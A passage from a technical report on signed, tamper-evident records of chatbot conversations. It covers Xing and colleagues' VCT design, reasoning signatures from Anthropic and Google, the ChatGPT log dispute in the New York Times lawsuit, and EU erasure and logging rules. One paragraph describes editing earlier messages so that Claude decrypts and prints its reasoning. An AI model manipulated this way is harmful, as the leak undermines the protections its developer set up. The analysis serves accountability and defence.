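Branching from an early point in a long conversation takes more data. The phone has to confirm that the exchange it branches from belongs to the signed history, but it may not have kept any of the text. Because each hash covers the full text, the server has to send every later exchange on the branch. If a user goes back to the start of a conversation with 200 exchanges of 21 kilobytes each, that is about 4 megabytes. Xing and colleagues exclude conversation text from their estimate of the added traffic. A revised design could hash the text separately and put only that hash in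 the chain, so the phone would need only a few short values for each exchange.

Next, the user wants to show a doctor the chatbot's answer that the dose was unsafe. The server proves to the phone that exchange 2 belongs to the signed account. It then builds a new hash chain from only the selected exchanges and signs the end of it. The phone checks this chain and signs it too. The doctor can check both signatures without contacting the company, and would notice if someone had changed, removed or reordered anything after the signing.

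The doctor cannot tell what the user left out, because the new chain has no link to the rest of the conversation, including exchange 2′, where the system gave the opposite answer. A user could also leave out an earlier message that told the system to call every dose unsafe. A court would need the whole conversation, or at least a marker for each gap.

Finally, the user deletes the conversation. The server replaces its root in the account tree with

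D = H("DEL_SESSION" ∥ old root ∥ time of deletion)

and both sides sign the new account root. Erasing the text is a separate step, and the signatures do not prove that it happened. The company could mark the conversation as deleted and keep a copy. The server also keeps the old root, which raises the question of whether a hash left after deletion is still personal data. The doctor's excerpt remains valid because its signatures do not depend on the original conversation.

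### Catching a server that shows different histories

The user's signature helps guard against a company showing the user and a court different versions of a record, because the court can insist on a root that the user has signed, and the company cannot forge that signature. The company could still present an old root from before the exchange. The user can expose this only if they kept a later root.

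A company could also show the phone and the laptop different histories. To detect this, the devices first fetch the latest state from the server and stop exchanging chat messages with it. They then send each other their account roots, with both signatures, over an encrypted connection. If the roots match, the devices have the same history. If they differ, the company has signed two incompatible versions. The comparison took about 0.3 milliseconds in tests because the devices exchange only roots and signatures.

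Xing and colleagues' procedure for outsiders to check this evidence has a gap. It accepts any two different roots with valid signatures from both sides, but an honest company signs a new root after every exchange, so a dishonest user could present Monday's root and Tuesday's root as proof of a split. The company could defend itself with its record of the changes between them, but the procedure has no step for checking it. Certificate Transparency avoids this problem by including the number of records in each signed root. VCT could similarly number each comparison and have both sides sign the number along with the root.

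Devices also have to combine changes made at the same time. If the phone and the laptop both add to one conversation, the server keeps both additions as branches. Deletion needs a stricter rule, because no merge makes sense if the phone deletes a conversation while the laptop adds to it. A device can delete only if it has the latest account root, and every other device has to verify the deletion before it adds anything new.

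A further check stops the server from withholding an exchange and adding it later. Suppose the phone asks for updates at 10:00 and receives a history whose latest signature dates from 9:40. An hour later, the server sends an exchange from the laptop dated 9:50. That exchange should have been in the earlier update, so the phone rejects it and treats it as evidence that the server withheld it.

This check depends on accurate clocks. If each device timestamped its own exchanges and the laptop's clock ran 15 minutes slow, the laptop would stamp a genuine exchange from 10:05 as 9:50, and the phone would reject it. The tests used artificial timestamps that always increased, so they don't show how often this would happen in practice.

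### What the prototype's tests measured

Xing and colleagues wrote the prototype in Python and ran it on an Intel Core i7 computer. They measured each setting 50 times, with up to 100 conversations and 500 exchanges. The table gives average times in milliseconds. "Update" means starting a conversation, adding an exchange, branching or deleting, and "merge" means combining changes from several devices.

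| Account | Text per exchange | Update | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Very short | About 0.3 | About 0.3 |
| 20 conversations | About 41 bytes | 1.7–1.8 | 4.4 |
| 100 conversations | Very short | 6.8–7.4 | 18.5 |
| 20 conversations | About 21 kilobytes | 8.5–9.1 | 58.3 |

The results for 100 conversations were measured with placeholder text much shorter than a real chat. A merge with 21 kilobytes per exchange took more than three times as long as the slowest merge with placeholder text, even though the account had only 20 conversations. Nobody has reported a test with both a large account and realistic text. The prototype recomputes more of the record than it needs to after each change, so a better implementation should be faster.

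The measurements exclude the model's response time, network delays and disk access. A chatbot usually takes seconds to answer, so a few milliseconds of hashing would hardly matter to the user. Network delays may matter more, because the phone has to send back a signature after every answer. The company would also have to run these operations for millions of accounts at once, which the tests did not cover.

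The hashes, signatures and related data took up 20,896 bytes in the 20-conversation account, however long the text was. This was three times the size of the placeholder text but 0.9% of the size of the realistic text. That total is for a fairly new account. Signed roots accumulate over years of use, and Xing and colleagues expect a long-running service to need some way of archiving or pruning them.

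The prototype uses Ed25519, a signature scheme on an elliptic curve of about 256 bits, the size that came under suspicion in December 2026. Newer signatures would take more space. If the company kept two signatures from the smallest version of ML-DSA for each exchange, they would take 4,840 bytes, or about 23% of a 21-kilobyte exchange. Signing once every ten exchanges would reduce this to about 2%, but the latest few exchanges would not yet be signed.

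The prototype passed all of its security tests, which included altered excerpts, invalid signatures and conflicting account roots. Its developers designed these tests themselves, so the results mainly confirm that the code follows the design.

### Where the guarantee stops

A valid signature shows that both sides confirmed a record, but users still have to trust the company for some of what the record contains. The server fills in the model's name, so a company could quietly switch to a cheaper model and keep recording the name of the better one, and every signature would still be valid. The fields that Xing and colleagues list also don't include the system prompt, although a company could add it to the model description. They suggest combining VCT with attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which software it has loaded.

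VCT records an exchange only after the server has returned an answer. If the server crashes or a filter blocks the answer, the question is missing from the signed record. This would be a serious gap if, for example, a user described an emergency and there was a dispute about why no reply came.

The user can also keep an exchange out of the record. The phone receives the answer before it signs, so a modified app could display the answer and then withhold the signature. The company would still have its ordinary logs, but these lack the user's confirmation.

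The design does not cover lost or stolen keys. A user who loses every device also loses the secret behind the signing key. Someone who steals a device and learns the password can sign in the user's name, and the user would have trouble proving the signature was not theirs. The signing key also depends partly on the password, so changing the password produces a new key, but VCT has no procedure for replacing the old key with the new one. A real service would need such a procedure from the start, since people often change or forget passwords.

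The design also depends on software that the company probably supplies. An app that skipped the checks could sign whatever the server sent, and the user would appear to confirm a false record without knowing it. This is worse than an app that only fails to check a log, because the false record carries the user's signature. Independent apps or published source code would help. Someone who uses only one device also has no second device to compare it with, and would have to keep account roots elsewhere, perhaps with a witness service.

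A user and a company acting together could sign an invented conversation and give it any date they liked. An employee with an account and access to the company's signing key could do this alone. Xing and colleagues exclude collusion from their analysis. An outside timestamp would at least prevent backdating. The paper describes the account roots as publicly anchored but does not specify where.

### A record the user cannot deny

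Because the user signs the record, they cannot credibly deny it later. Xing and colleagues count this as a security goal, since it stops a user from disowning a conversation or blaming the company for an answer its system never gave. The signature also protects the user, because a company that cannot forge it has no way to invent an incriminating question and attribute it to them.

Some messaging systems, by contrast, are designed to prevent users from proving to others who wrote a message. Off-the-Record Messaging, a protocol from 2004, attaches a code to each message, computed with a secret key that both people hold. The recipient knows that the message is genuine because nobody else has the key. A third person cannot tell which of the two wrote it, because either of them could have computed the code. If one of them later publishes the conversation, the other can say that it is a forgery,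 and the codes cannot disprove this.

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, usually without thinking that the conversation could become evidence. A thief who copied a VCT server's database would get both the text and the signatures, and could prove to an employer or a former spouse that the conversations were real. Mail servers add signatures to emails to fight spam, and in 2016 people used them in a similar way to confirm that some of the leaked emails of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, were genuine.

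Losing deniability may matter less in court, where lawyers already use unsigned chat records. A judge who has a seized phone and the company's logs may not care that someone could in theory have forged them. The loss would matter more outside court, where leaked text often circulates with nothing to show whether it is real.

One compromise is for only the company to sign. The user would then have a receipt that the company could not disown, without having signed their own words. However, the company could add a question that the user never asked. The user's device might notice, but the user could not prove it to anyone else. This still seems a better default for everyday conversations than signing everything. Users could add their own signature when they expect to need proof, such as when they share an excerpt.

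### The signatures that AI companies already use

Two large AI companies already attach what they call signatures to parts of a model's reasoning. The cryptographer Matthew Green learned of one from an error message while setting up an AI agent. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), he wonders why anyone would sign a model's reasoning.

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. A developer's software sends the conversation so far with each new request, and it can include the earlier reasoning so that the model can build on it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers, explains that each block of reasoning has a "signature" field with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the software sends a block back, Anthropic's interface uses this field to check that Claude, Anthropic's model, generated it. The readable text in the block is at most a summary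 written by a different model. In the documentation's examples, the answer itself has no signature.

Anthropic tells developers not to interpret or parse the field and describes no way for an outsider to verify it, unlike a digital signature that anyone can check with a public key. A developer can send the block back to see whether Anthropic's interface accepts it, but has to trust the result.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface for newer models also checks that each block of reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to drop the affected reasoning instead. The check applies to every developer account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

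The check is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. A user could edit the messages before a block of reasoning to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it, and the check makes this harder.

Linking reasoning to everything before it is similar to including the previous hash in each VCT exchange. However, the reasoning link protects the company from changes by developers and doesn't let developers detect changes by the company.

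It is also weak evidence of what Claude said earlier. Developers supply the conversation history and can leave out old reasoning, so a developer could insert an invented answer and ask Claude to continue. The next block of reasoning would match a history that contains the invented answer. An edit to the latest answer would also go undetected if no reasoning came after it.

Google's signatures on reasoning from its Gemini models mainly let the model continue that reasoning. Google's *Thought signatures*, the version for its cloud customers, compares a signature to a "save state" that lets the model resume after using an outside tool. Google's *Thought Signatures*, the general version for developers, says that if a Gemini 3 model has called a tool during the current turn, the request fails unless it includes the signature. Developers can omit the signature from ordinary text without causing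 an error. The documentation also gives a dummy value that skips the check, for cases such as transferring a conversation from another model.

The Korean edition of Google's *Thought signatures* says that a signature is linked to the wider conversation and that developers should return it only within the same conversation, model and cloud project. If a developer has edited an earlier turn, the service leaves out the reasoning that no longer matches and answers anyway, so a successful request does not show that the history is genuine.

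Neither company designed these signatures to help people prove what a chatbot told them. Anthropic's own apps handle the reasoning blocks automatically, so a user in a dispute would probably never have seen one or kept a copy.

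## The dispute over ChatGPT logs in the New York Times lawsuit

On 27 December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft for copying millions of Times articles. Other news publishers brought similar cases, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles them together. A main issue is how often ChatGPT repeats the publishers' articles in its answers. The best evidence is the record of those answers, which OpenAI holds. For much of the case, the two sides have argued about which conversations OpenAI deleted or replaced and what it blacked out.

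### The order to stop deleting

OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it, according to its article *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The company compresses older logs and moves them to long-term storage, where its staff can search only a little metadata, such as the date.

In the United States, a company facing a lawsuit has to suspend its routine deletion of relevant records, which is called a litigation hold. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep its logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who supervises the exchange of evidence, refused to make it keep all of them. She asked instead whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

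In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 13 May to preserve and separate all the log data that it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law required deletion. According to the order, OpenAI had conceded to the court that it had not retained a "fraction" of the conversations on its Free, Plus and Pro plans, but did not explain how large the fraction was.

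Three days after the first order, Wang (2025) refused OpenAI's request to reconsider it. OpenAI had argued that it still had tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang would not assume that deleted chats resemble the ones OpenAI keeps. At a hearing, she had described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete all their chats. If many users do this, a sample of the surviving chats will understate the copying, however large the sample is.

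In an objection filed with the district judge, Sidney Stein, on 3 June, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. As part of a court-ordered test, OpenAI later searched chats that were awaiting deletion, but the result is blacked out in the version made public.

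The two sides eventually agreed to end the order. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, ended the requirement that OpenAI preserve newly deleted data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The agreement did not change the ordinary duty to preserve evidence.

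### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI told the publishers that it could not readily search the compressed logs, so they agreed to use a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In August 2025 they chose nearly 20 million conversations from a list of metadata that OpenAI had supplied months earlier. OpenAI began to retrieve and decompress the conversations and remove personal information from them.

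The publishers wanted the whole sample, but OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations that matched search terms. In an objection of 24 November, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million in the sample. The others belonged to people with no part in the lawsuit, who might have asked about their finances or immigration status. In a letter to the court, the publishers called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

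Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 10 November, and she refused to reconsider. She reasoned that OpenAI would not have spent time and money de-identifying 20 million conversations unless it meant to hand them over or was using the process as a tactic. In December OpenAI (2025) complained that she had called users' privacy concerns sincere and then minimised them.

Stein affirmed her order on 5 January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he was satisfied with the privacy protections, which included the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a protective order. He also thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose phone calls the government had wiretapped, because the users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course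 of business. This reasoning is harder to apply to chats that a user has deleted.

OpenAI had delivered the sample on 15 December, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing a month later, Wang asked how there could be over a thousand redactions per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI then supplied a version with fewer redactions, but the publishers say it still hides some of their names and web addresses.

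In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her finding that OpenAI's witness was not properly prepared and that the pattern of objections and answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these conversations predate OpenAI's filter against repeating protected text, and that Wang put off deciding whether to penalise OpenAI.

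### The motion for sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that it destroyed billions of consumer conversations after the lawsuit began because users had deleted them or turned off the setting that saves them. They also allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all the logs from its interface for software developers, and that it compressed tens of billions of other conversations on at least 24 occasions.

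Deleted conversations are permanently lost, but compressed ones can be recovered, and OpenAI decompressed millions of them for the sample. The publishers often count the two together. They can reasonably complain that compression made the evidence slower and more expensive to search.

Much of the publishers' evidence comes from when they questioned OpenAI's witness for the second time, in April 2026, and most of his answers are redacted in the public version. The table separates the publishers' allegations from what OpenAI has acknowledged and what the judges have said. Some of OpenAI's acknowledgements are public only because the publishers cite them.

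| Subject | Publishers' allegation | OpenAI's acknowledgement | Judges' statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | OpenAI destroyed billions of chats that it had a duty to keep | It did not retain a "fraction" of consumer chats | No ruling on whether OpenAI broke its duty |
| Replacement | OpenAI replaced up to 10% of the sample and skewed it | Its lawyers reported a "processing error" | No ruling |
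| Redaction | 19 billion redactions hid relevant text | It used an AI tool and was "intentionally robust" | Wang called the first version "unusable" at a hearing |
| Searching | OpenAI hid tools that could search the logs | It says the publishers have mischaracterised events | Wang found that OpenAI obstructed the first questioning of its witness, but has not ruled on the tools |

The publishers also allege that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the order of 13 May. That allegation is hard to reconcile with the agreement they signed that October, which mentions data tables OpenAI had created in response to the order, though the tables may have been incomplete. In February 2026 Wang said that whether and how OpenAI had complied was an ongoing issue.

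OpenAI filed its opposition to the publishers' sanctions motion in mid-August. It argues that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI says it spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American legal history. It also argues that the publishers have presented routine practices as misconduct, according to Mealey’s *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

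Each side has also accused the other of destroying data. In November 2024 the publishers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from a machine used to inspect training data. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* attributes the erasure to a change the Times had requested, which wiped the folders on a temporary drive, and says the Times only had to run its searches again. OpenAI accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its use of OpenAI's models.

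The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying. They also want the jury told of this and OpenAI to pay their costs. Under the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, a court may tell a jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if a party meant to deprive the other side of it. Otherwise the court can only repair the harm. MLex's *Microsoft says sanctioning OpenAI in US copyright suit would spur 'spillover prejudice'* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which is also a defendant, warned of "spillover prejudice" from sanctions against OpenAI, because the publishers do not accuse Microsoft of destroying anything.

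On 4 September, OpenAI and Microsoft asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, in OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). OpenAI's timeline of the case runs to 30 October and lists no ruling on sanctions, but the company chooses what to include.

### How much of the sample changed

The publishers give more than one figure for the conversations that OpenAI replaced. In one passage, they allege that it replaced over a million, or 5%, after deletions, and another 731,402 after a processing error. Elsewhere they describe the second group as another 5%, although 731,402 is only 3.7% of 20 million, and they give the total as 10% or more than two million.

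| Reason for replacement | Conversations | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| Processing error | 731,402 | 3.7% |
| Total | About 1.73 million | 8.7% |

The publishers probably rounded 3.7% up to 5% before adding the two figures. For the total to reach two million, deletions would have to account for about 1.27 million conversations, or 6.3%. The public version hides the exact number.

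The number of conversations OpenAI replaced matters less than which ones it replaced. If 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample were relevant, replacing 1.73 million at random would remove about 17 to 104 of them. If there were 200, someone who knew which ones they were could remove them all by replacing 0.001% of the sample.

More specifically, the publishers allege that the replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages while answering. Their expert's figures are blacked out. The sets of 78 million and 10 million conversations would not help, because they contain no conversations with web lookups.

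### What a saved root would have shown

In August 2025, when the publishers chose the sample, OpenAI could have hashed every conversation into a Merkle tree and given the root to the publishers and the court. Each conversation would then have had a fixed position in the tree, and OpenAI would have had to supply an inclusion proof of 25 hashes (800 bytes) for each position when it delivered the conversations. A deleted conversation would have left a gap, and a replacement would have failed the check. The publishers could have detected the 731,402 replacements this way, instead of learning about them from an email that OpenAI's lawyers sent in January 2026.

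A list of identification numbers would also reveal a missing conversation, but not an altered one delivered under its old number. OpenAI could have given the publishers all 20 million hashes as well as the root. The hashes would take up 640 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

OpenAI would have had to decompress the conversations before hashing their text, and decompression was part of the slow work that followed. It would be easier to hash each conversation when first storing it, and to keep the hash with the date in the searchable metadata. The list that OpenAI handed over before August would then already have committed the company to the contents of the conversations.

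Hashes would also have helped with a smaller argument. In May 2026 the publishers asked whether a dataset they had found under another name was the set of 78 million conversations. OpenAI replied that it was, and that the publishers had been able to inspect it since April 2025. If both copies were in the same format, comparing two hashes would have answered the question in seconds.

The root could not have stopped OpenAI from deleting anything. It also could not have shown that OpenAI still had the text, because a company can delete the conversations, keep their hashes and still compute the same root. To check this, a neutral auditor would have to request some of the conversations. If 5% were missing, a random sample of 100 would include at least one missing conversation more than 99% of the time.

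Such regular checks would also help to show when conversations were lost, which matters because OpenAI's duties changed. Deleting a sampled conversation on 20 September 2025 could have violated the order of 13 May. By 1 October that order no longer covered new deletions, so to challenge one made then, the publishers would have to rely on OpenAI's ordinary duty to preserve evidence.

A gap in the tree looks the same whether a user asked for the deletion, a program failed or an employee destroyed the conversation to hide it. To tell these apart, a court would need a log of deletions that records the time, the reason and the person or program responsible. The company would still write the reasons itself, so a deletion marker that the user also signs, as in Xing and colleagues' design, would be better evidence that the user had asked for the deletion. Hashes cannot settle whether OpenAI was legally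 entitled to carry out the request during a lawsuit.

A root from August 2025 would also provide no evidence about conversations that had disappeared earlier, including most of the billions in the publishers' complaint. Evidence about those would require a log that began by December 2023.

### Replacing a missing conversation fairly

The publishers object that OpenAI chose the replacements itself. The two sides could have prevented this by drawing a reserve list in random order at the start and committing to it along with the sample. If a conversation then became unavailable, the next one on the list would replace it, and neither side could choose the replacement.

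A reserve list cannot correct the bias that deletions introduce. For example, a sample of 20 million conversations might include 1,000 that contain newspaper text. If people who have got round a paywall are more likely to delete their chats, users might delete one million conversations, including 200 of those 1,000. That would leave 800 in the other 19 million. One million replacements, drawn at random from similar surviving chats, would contain about 42 more. The repaired sample would then have 842 instead of 1,000, so it would understate the copying by about 16% even though OpenAI had replaced only 5% of the conversations.

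For this reason it would be better to leave the gaps in the sample and report them separately, so that experts could argue about what the missing conversations probably contained. If replacements bring the sample back up to 20 million, it looks complete, and someone who was not told about them would have no reason to ask whether any conversations were missing.

### Redaction that others can check

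Removing a person's name changes a conversation's hash. If OpenAI had committed to a hash of each original conversation, every redacted conversation would fail the check, and the publishers could not tell whether OpenAI had removed a name or rewritten an answer.

The solution is to hash the parts of a conversation separately. For each part xᵢ, the company generates a secret random value sᵢ and computes

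fᵢ = H(sᵢ ∥ xᵢ)

For a conversation with four parts, the hash of the whole is then

r = H(f₁ ∥ f₂ ∥ f₃ ∥ f₄)

and r goes into the Merkle tree. In the following example, the company hides the user's name and leaves the rest readable.

| Part | Content | What the company hands over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's name | f₁ only |
| 2 | A request to summarise a Times article | The text and s₂ |
| 3 | ChatGPT's answer | The text and s₃ |
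| 4 | The address of the web page it consulted | The text and s₄ |

The publishers compute f₂, f₃ and f₄, join them with the f₁ they received and hash the result. If the hash equals r, and r has a valid inclusion proof, the three visible parts are unchanged and the company has hidden exactly one part. Some digital identity documents use the same method to let people prove their age without revealing their address.

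The secret random values prevent anyone from recovering a hidden phone number by guessing. Without them, someone could hash every possible ten-digit number until one matched. There are only ten billion, and a modern graphics card can hash them all within seconds.

The company has to decide how to divide the text before it saves the root. If each message is one part, hiding a single name hides the whole message. Dividing the text into words allows precise redactions but requires many more hashes. Sending a separate 32-byte hash for each of 19 billion redactions would take about 600 gigabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

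This method shows where OpenAI hid text, but not whether it had a good reason, because a hidden "Jane Smith" looks the same as a hidden "nytimes.com". The judge could appoint a neutral expert to examine a random sample of the redactions without showing them to the publishers. OpenAI would give the expert the original text and random value for each one, and could not substitute harmless text because the hash would not match. If 1% of the redactions were unjustified, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

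### Keeping chats that users have deleted

When a user on the Free, Plus, Pro or Team plan deleted a chat while the preservation order was in force, it disappeared from their account, but OpenAI kept a copy. The order also covered most customers of the developer interface, except those whose contracts ruled out any storage. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI stored the copies separately and allowed only a small legal and security team to access them. In October 2025, it still held data from April to September of that year and had not given it to the publishers.

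OpenAI argues that this harmed people who had nothing to do with the case and had chosen to delete their chats. The objection seems strong insofar as people delete chats for reasons unrelated to newspapers, such as having discussed an illness or a divorce. A store of deleted chats is also an attractive target for thieves. OpenAI's deletion policy makes an exception for legal duties, but few users would expect a newspaper's copyright claim to trigger it. But if a company could keep deleting chats whenever users asked, a user who might have infringed copyright could have the evidence erased, as in Wang's example.

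A company could erase the text of a conversation and keep only its hash, if the law on erasure allows that. But the hash would not help the publishers, who need to read ChatGPT's answers to find out whether it copied an article.

The publishers had suggested that OpenAI search each month's logs for their articles before deleting or compressing the logs. If their estimate of the share of relevant conversations also applied to deleted chats, OpenAI would have kept between 10,000 and 60,000 chats out of every billion and destroyed the rest. It could also have recorded the total number of chats searched, so that experts could estimate how common the copying was.

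Keeping only the chats that a search tool selected would have been much less intrusive than keeping everything, although OpenAI would still have had to scan chats that people had asked it to delete. The tool's results would also have determined which evidence survived, so the publishers would have needed a way to test it on known examples. OpenAI told the court in 2025 that it had no such tool and would have to build one. The publishers now allege that OpenAI had been running similar searches since 2023, and the court has yet to decide whether OpenAI misled it.

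## Erasing and correcting personal data in a log that cannot be changed

In the European Union, people can ask a company to correct or erase the data it holds about them, and the company often has to comply. This creates a problem for a tamper-evident log, because a lawful deletion looks the same as an unlawful one unless the log's designers have planned for it. The usual solution is to store the text of a conversation in an ordinary database, where the company can delete it, and to put only a hash of the text in the log. This mostly works, but a hash can reveal the text it was computed from, and copies of deleted text often survive elsewhere.

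### Accuracy, erasure and breaches under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; European Union, 2016) has applied since May 2018 and covers most organisations that handle data about people in the EU. Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and the data subject is the person the data are about. A controller has to keep personal data accurate, protect them against unauthorised changes, and erase them once it no longer needs them. Data subjects can ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in certain circumstances, have the data erased. The controller normally has a month to respond.

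A controller can refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim or that EU law or the law of an EU member state requires it to keep. An American court order that suspends deletion is not itself a ground for refusal, although the exception for legal claims may cover some of the same data.

The GDPR also counts accidental or unlawful alteration of personal data as a personal data breach, so a company that finds that an intruder has edited its conversation records may have to report it. *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, explains that the company usually has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach. A company that cannot detect alterations may never become aware of one, so the duty to report is much more effective when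 the records are tamper-evident.

According to the same commentary, unlawful use of data is a breach only if security has also failed. An employee who rewrites a conversation without permission has clearly caused a breach. But if managers order the rewrite and staff make it from accounts with the right to edit, it is less clear that any security has failed. The company would probably have broken the GDPR's rules on accuracy and fairness, but it could argue that it had no breach to report. A regulator might reject that argument, but people whose records a company has deliberately rewritten still cannot count on the company to notify them.

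### The AI Act's logging duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep records. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, AI systems classed as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and policing, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The most detailed requirements are for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must at least show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who checked the result. Article 12 does not require the logs to be tamper-evident.

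artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* explains that the company providing a high-risk system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the same minimum applies to organisations that use the system, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The conflict between the two laws is therefore milder than it first appears, because the AI Act's minimum gives way where the GDPR requires earlier deletion.

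These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table shows the new dates, which are also in *Article 113*, and the duties that already apply.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR duties on accuracy, erasure and breaches | Apply since 2018 |
| AI Office's power to order companies to retain data | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
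| Logging for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Logging for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties start, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

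Most chatbot conversations fall outside the high-risk categories, so the logging duties will not apply to them. But the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act, can order a company to keep any data the Office considers necessary to check compliance with the Act, which might include conversations. This power covers most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as is the case with ChatGPT and Claude.

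One rule in the AI Act requires both deletion and a lasting record. If police use a high-risk system to search recorded footage for a suspect and the judge or other authority then refuses permission, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. They must still document in the police file that the search took place. A log for such a system must therefore allow the content of an entry to be deleted while keeping a record that the event happened.

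### Keeping the text outside the log

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) are the board's most detailed advice on records that are hard to change. The final version dates from July 2026, and Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports very few changes from the April 2025 draft.

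Parts of the guidelines do not apply to a blockchain that a single organisation runs for itself, which is similar to a company's private conversation log. However, the EDPB expects the technical measures in the guidelines to be useful there too. A company that writes its log's roots to a public blockchain has more reason to follow all of the guidelines.

The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse. If the designers of a blockchain provided no way to delete personal data, the controller may have to delete the entire chain. The EDPB therefore advises controllers to keep personal data off the chain and to record on it only something that can later prove that the data existed, such as a keyed hash or a cryptographic commitment. A commitment is a value that fixes some data without revealing them. Whoever made it can later disclose the data, and anyone can check that they match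 the commitment.

An ordinary hash seems to meet this description, but it hides very little if the data are easy to guess. Suppose a company logs the SHA-256 hash of a customer's British mobile number and then deletes the number. British mobile numbers consist of 07 and nine more digits, so there are at most 10⁹, or one billion, of them. A laptop that computes ten million hashes a second can try every number in

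10⁹ ÷ 10⁷ = 100 seconds

and the one that gives a matching hash is the customer's. If the log holds the hashes of a million customers, the same 100 seconds are enough for all of them, because the laptop can compare each hash it computes with the whole list.

To prevent this, the company can hash each number together with a secret random value called a salt, as in the method for redacting court evidence. While the company keeps the salt, it can hash the number again to show that the log is correct. When the customer asks for erasure, the company destroys both the number and the salt. Someone who suspects that the hash belongs to a particular number would then have to try every possible salt. A 128-bit salt has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, so trying them all at a trillion hashes a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

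Each record needs its own salt. If a million customers share one, the company cannot destroy it for one customer without losing the ability to check the other records. Anyone who steals the shared salt can also run the 100-second search against every record.

Many messages are short or follow a pattern, so it may be possible to guess them from their hashes, even though conversations are longer than phone numbers. A Merkle tree increases this risk because an inclusion proof contains hashes of other records. In the earlier tree of eight records, a user who asks for proof of record 3 receives h4, the hash of record 4. If record 4 belongs to someone else and consists of a name and a common illness, the user may be able to guess it. A salt in every record prevents the user from learning anything useful from h4.

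A salted hash still depends on the limits of computing, because in principle someone could try all the salts. The EDPB describes a stronger option, a "perfectly hiding" commitment, which is useless to everyone once the controller has deleted the data and the random value that went with them. A well-known example is the Pedersen commitment:

C = gᵐhʳ

Here g and h are fixed public values, m is a number that represents the record, and r is random. For every possible m, some value of r gives the same C, so after the company destroys r, no amount of computing can show which record C came from.

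This stronger privacy makes the commitment weaker as evidence. Suppose someone finds the number x for which h = gˣ. They can then pass off a different record, m′, as the original by presenting it with

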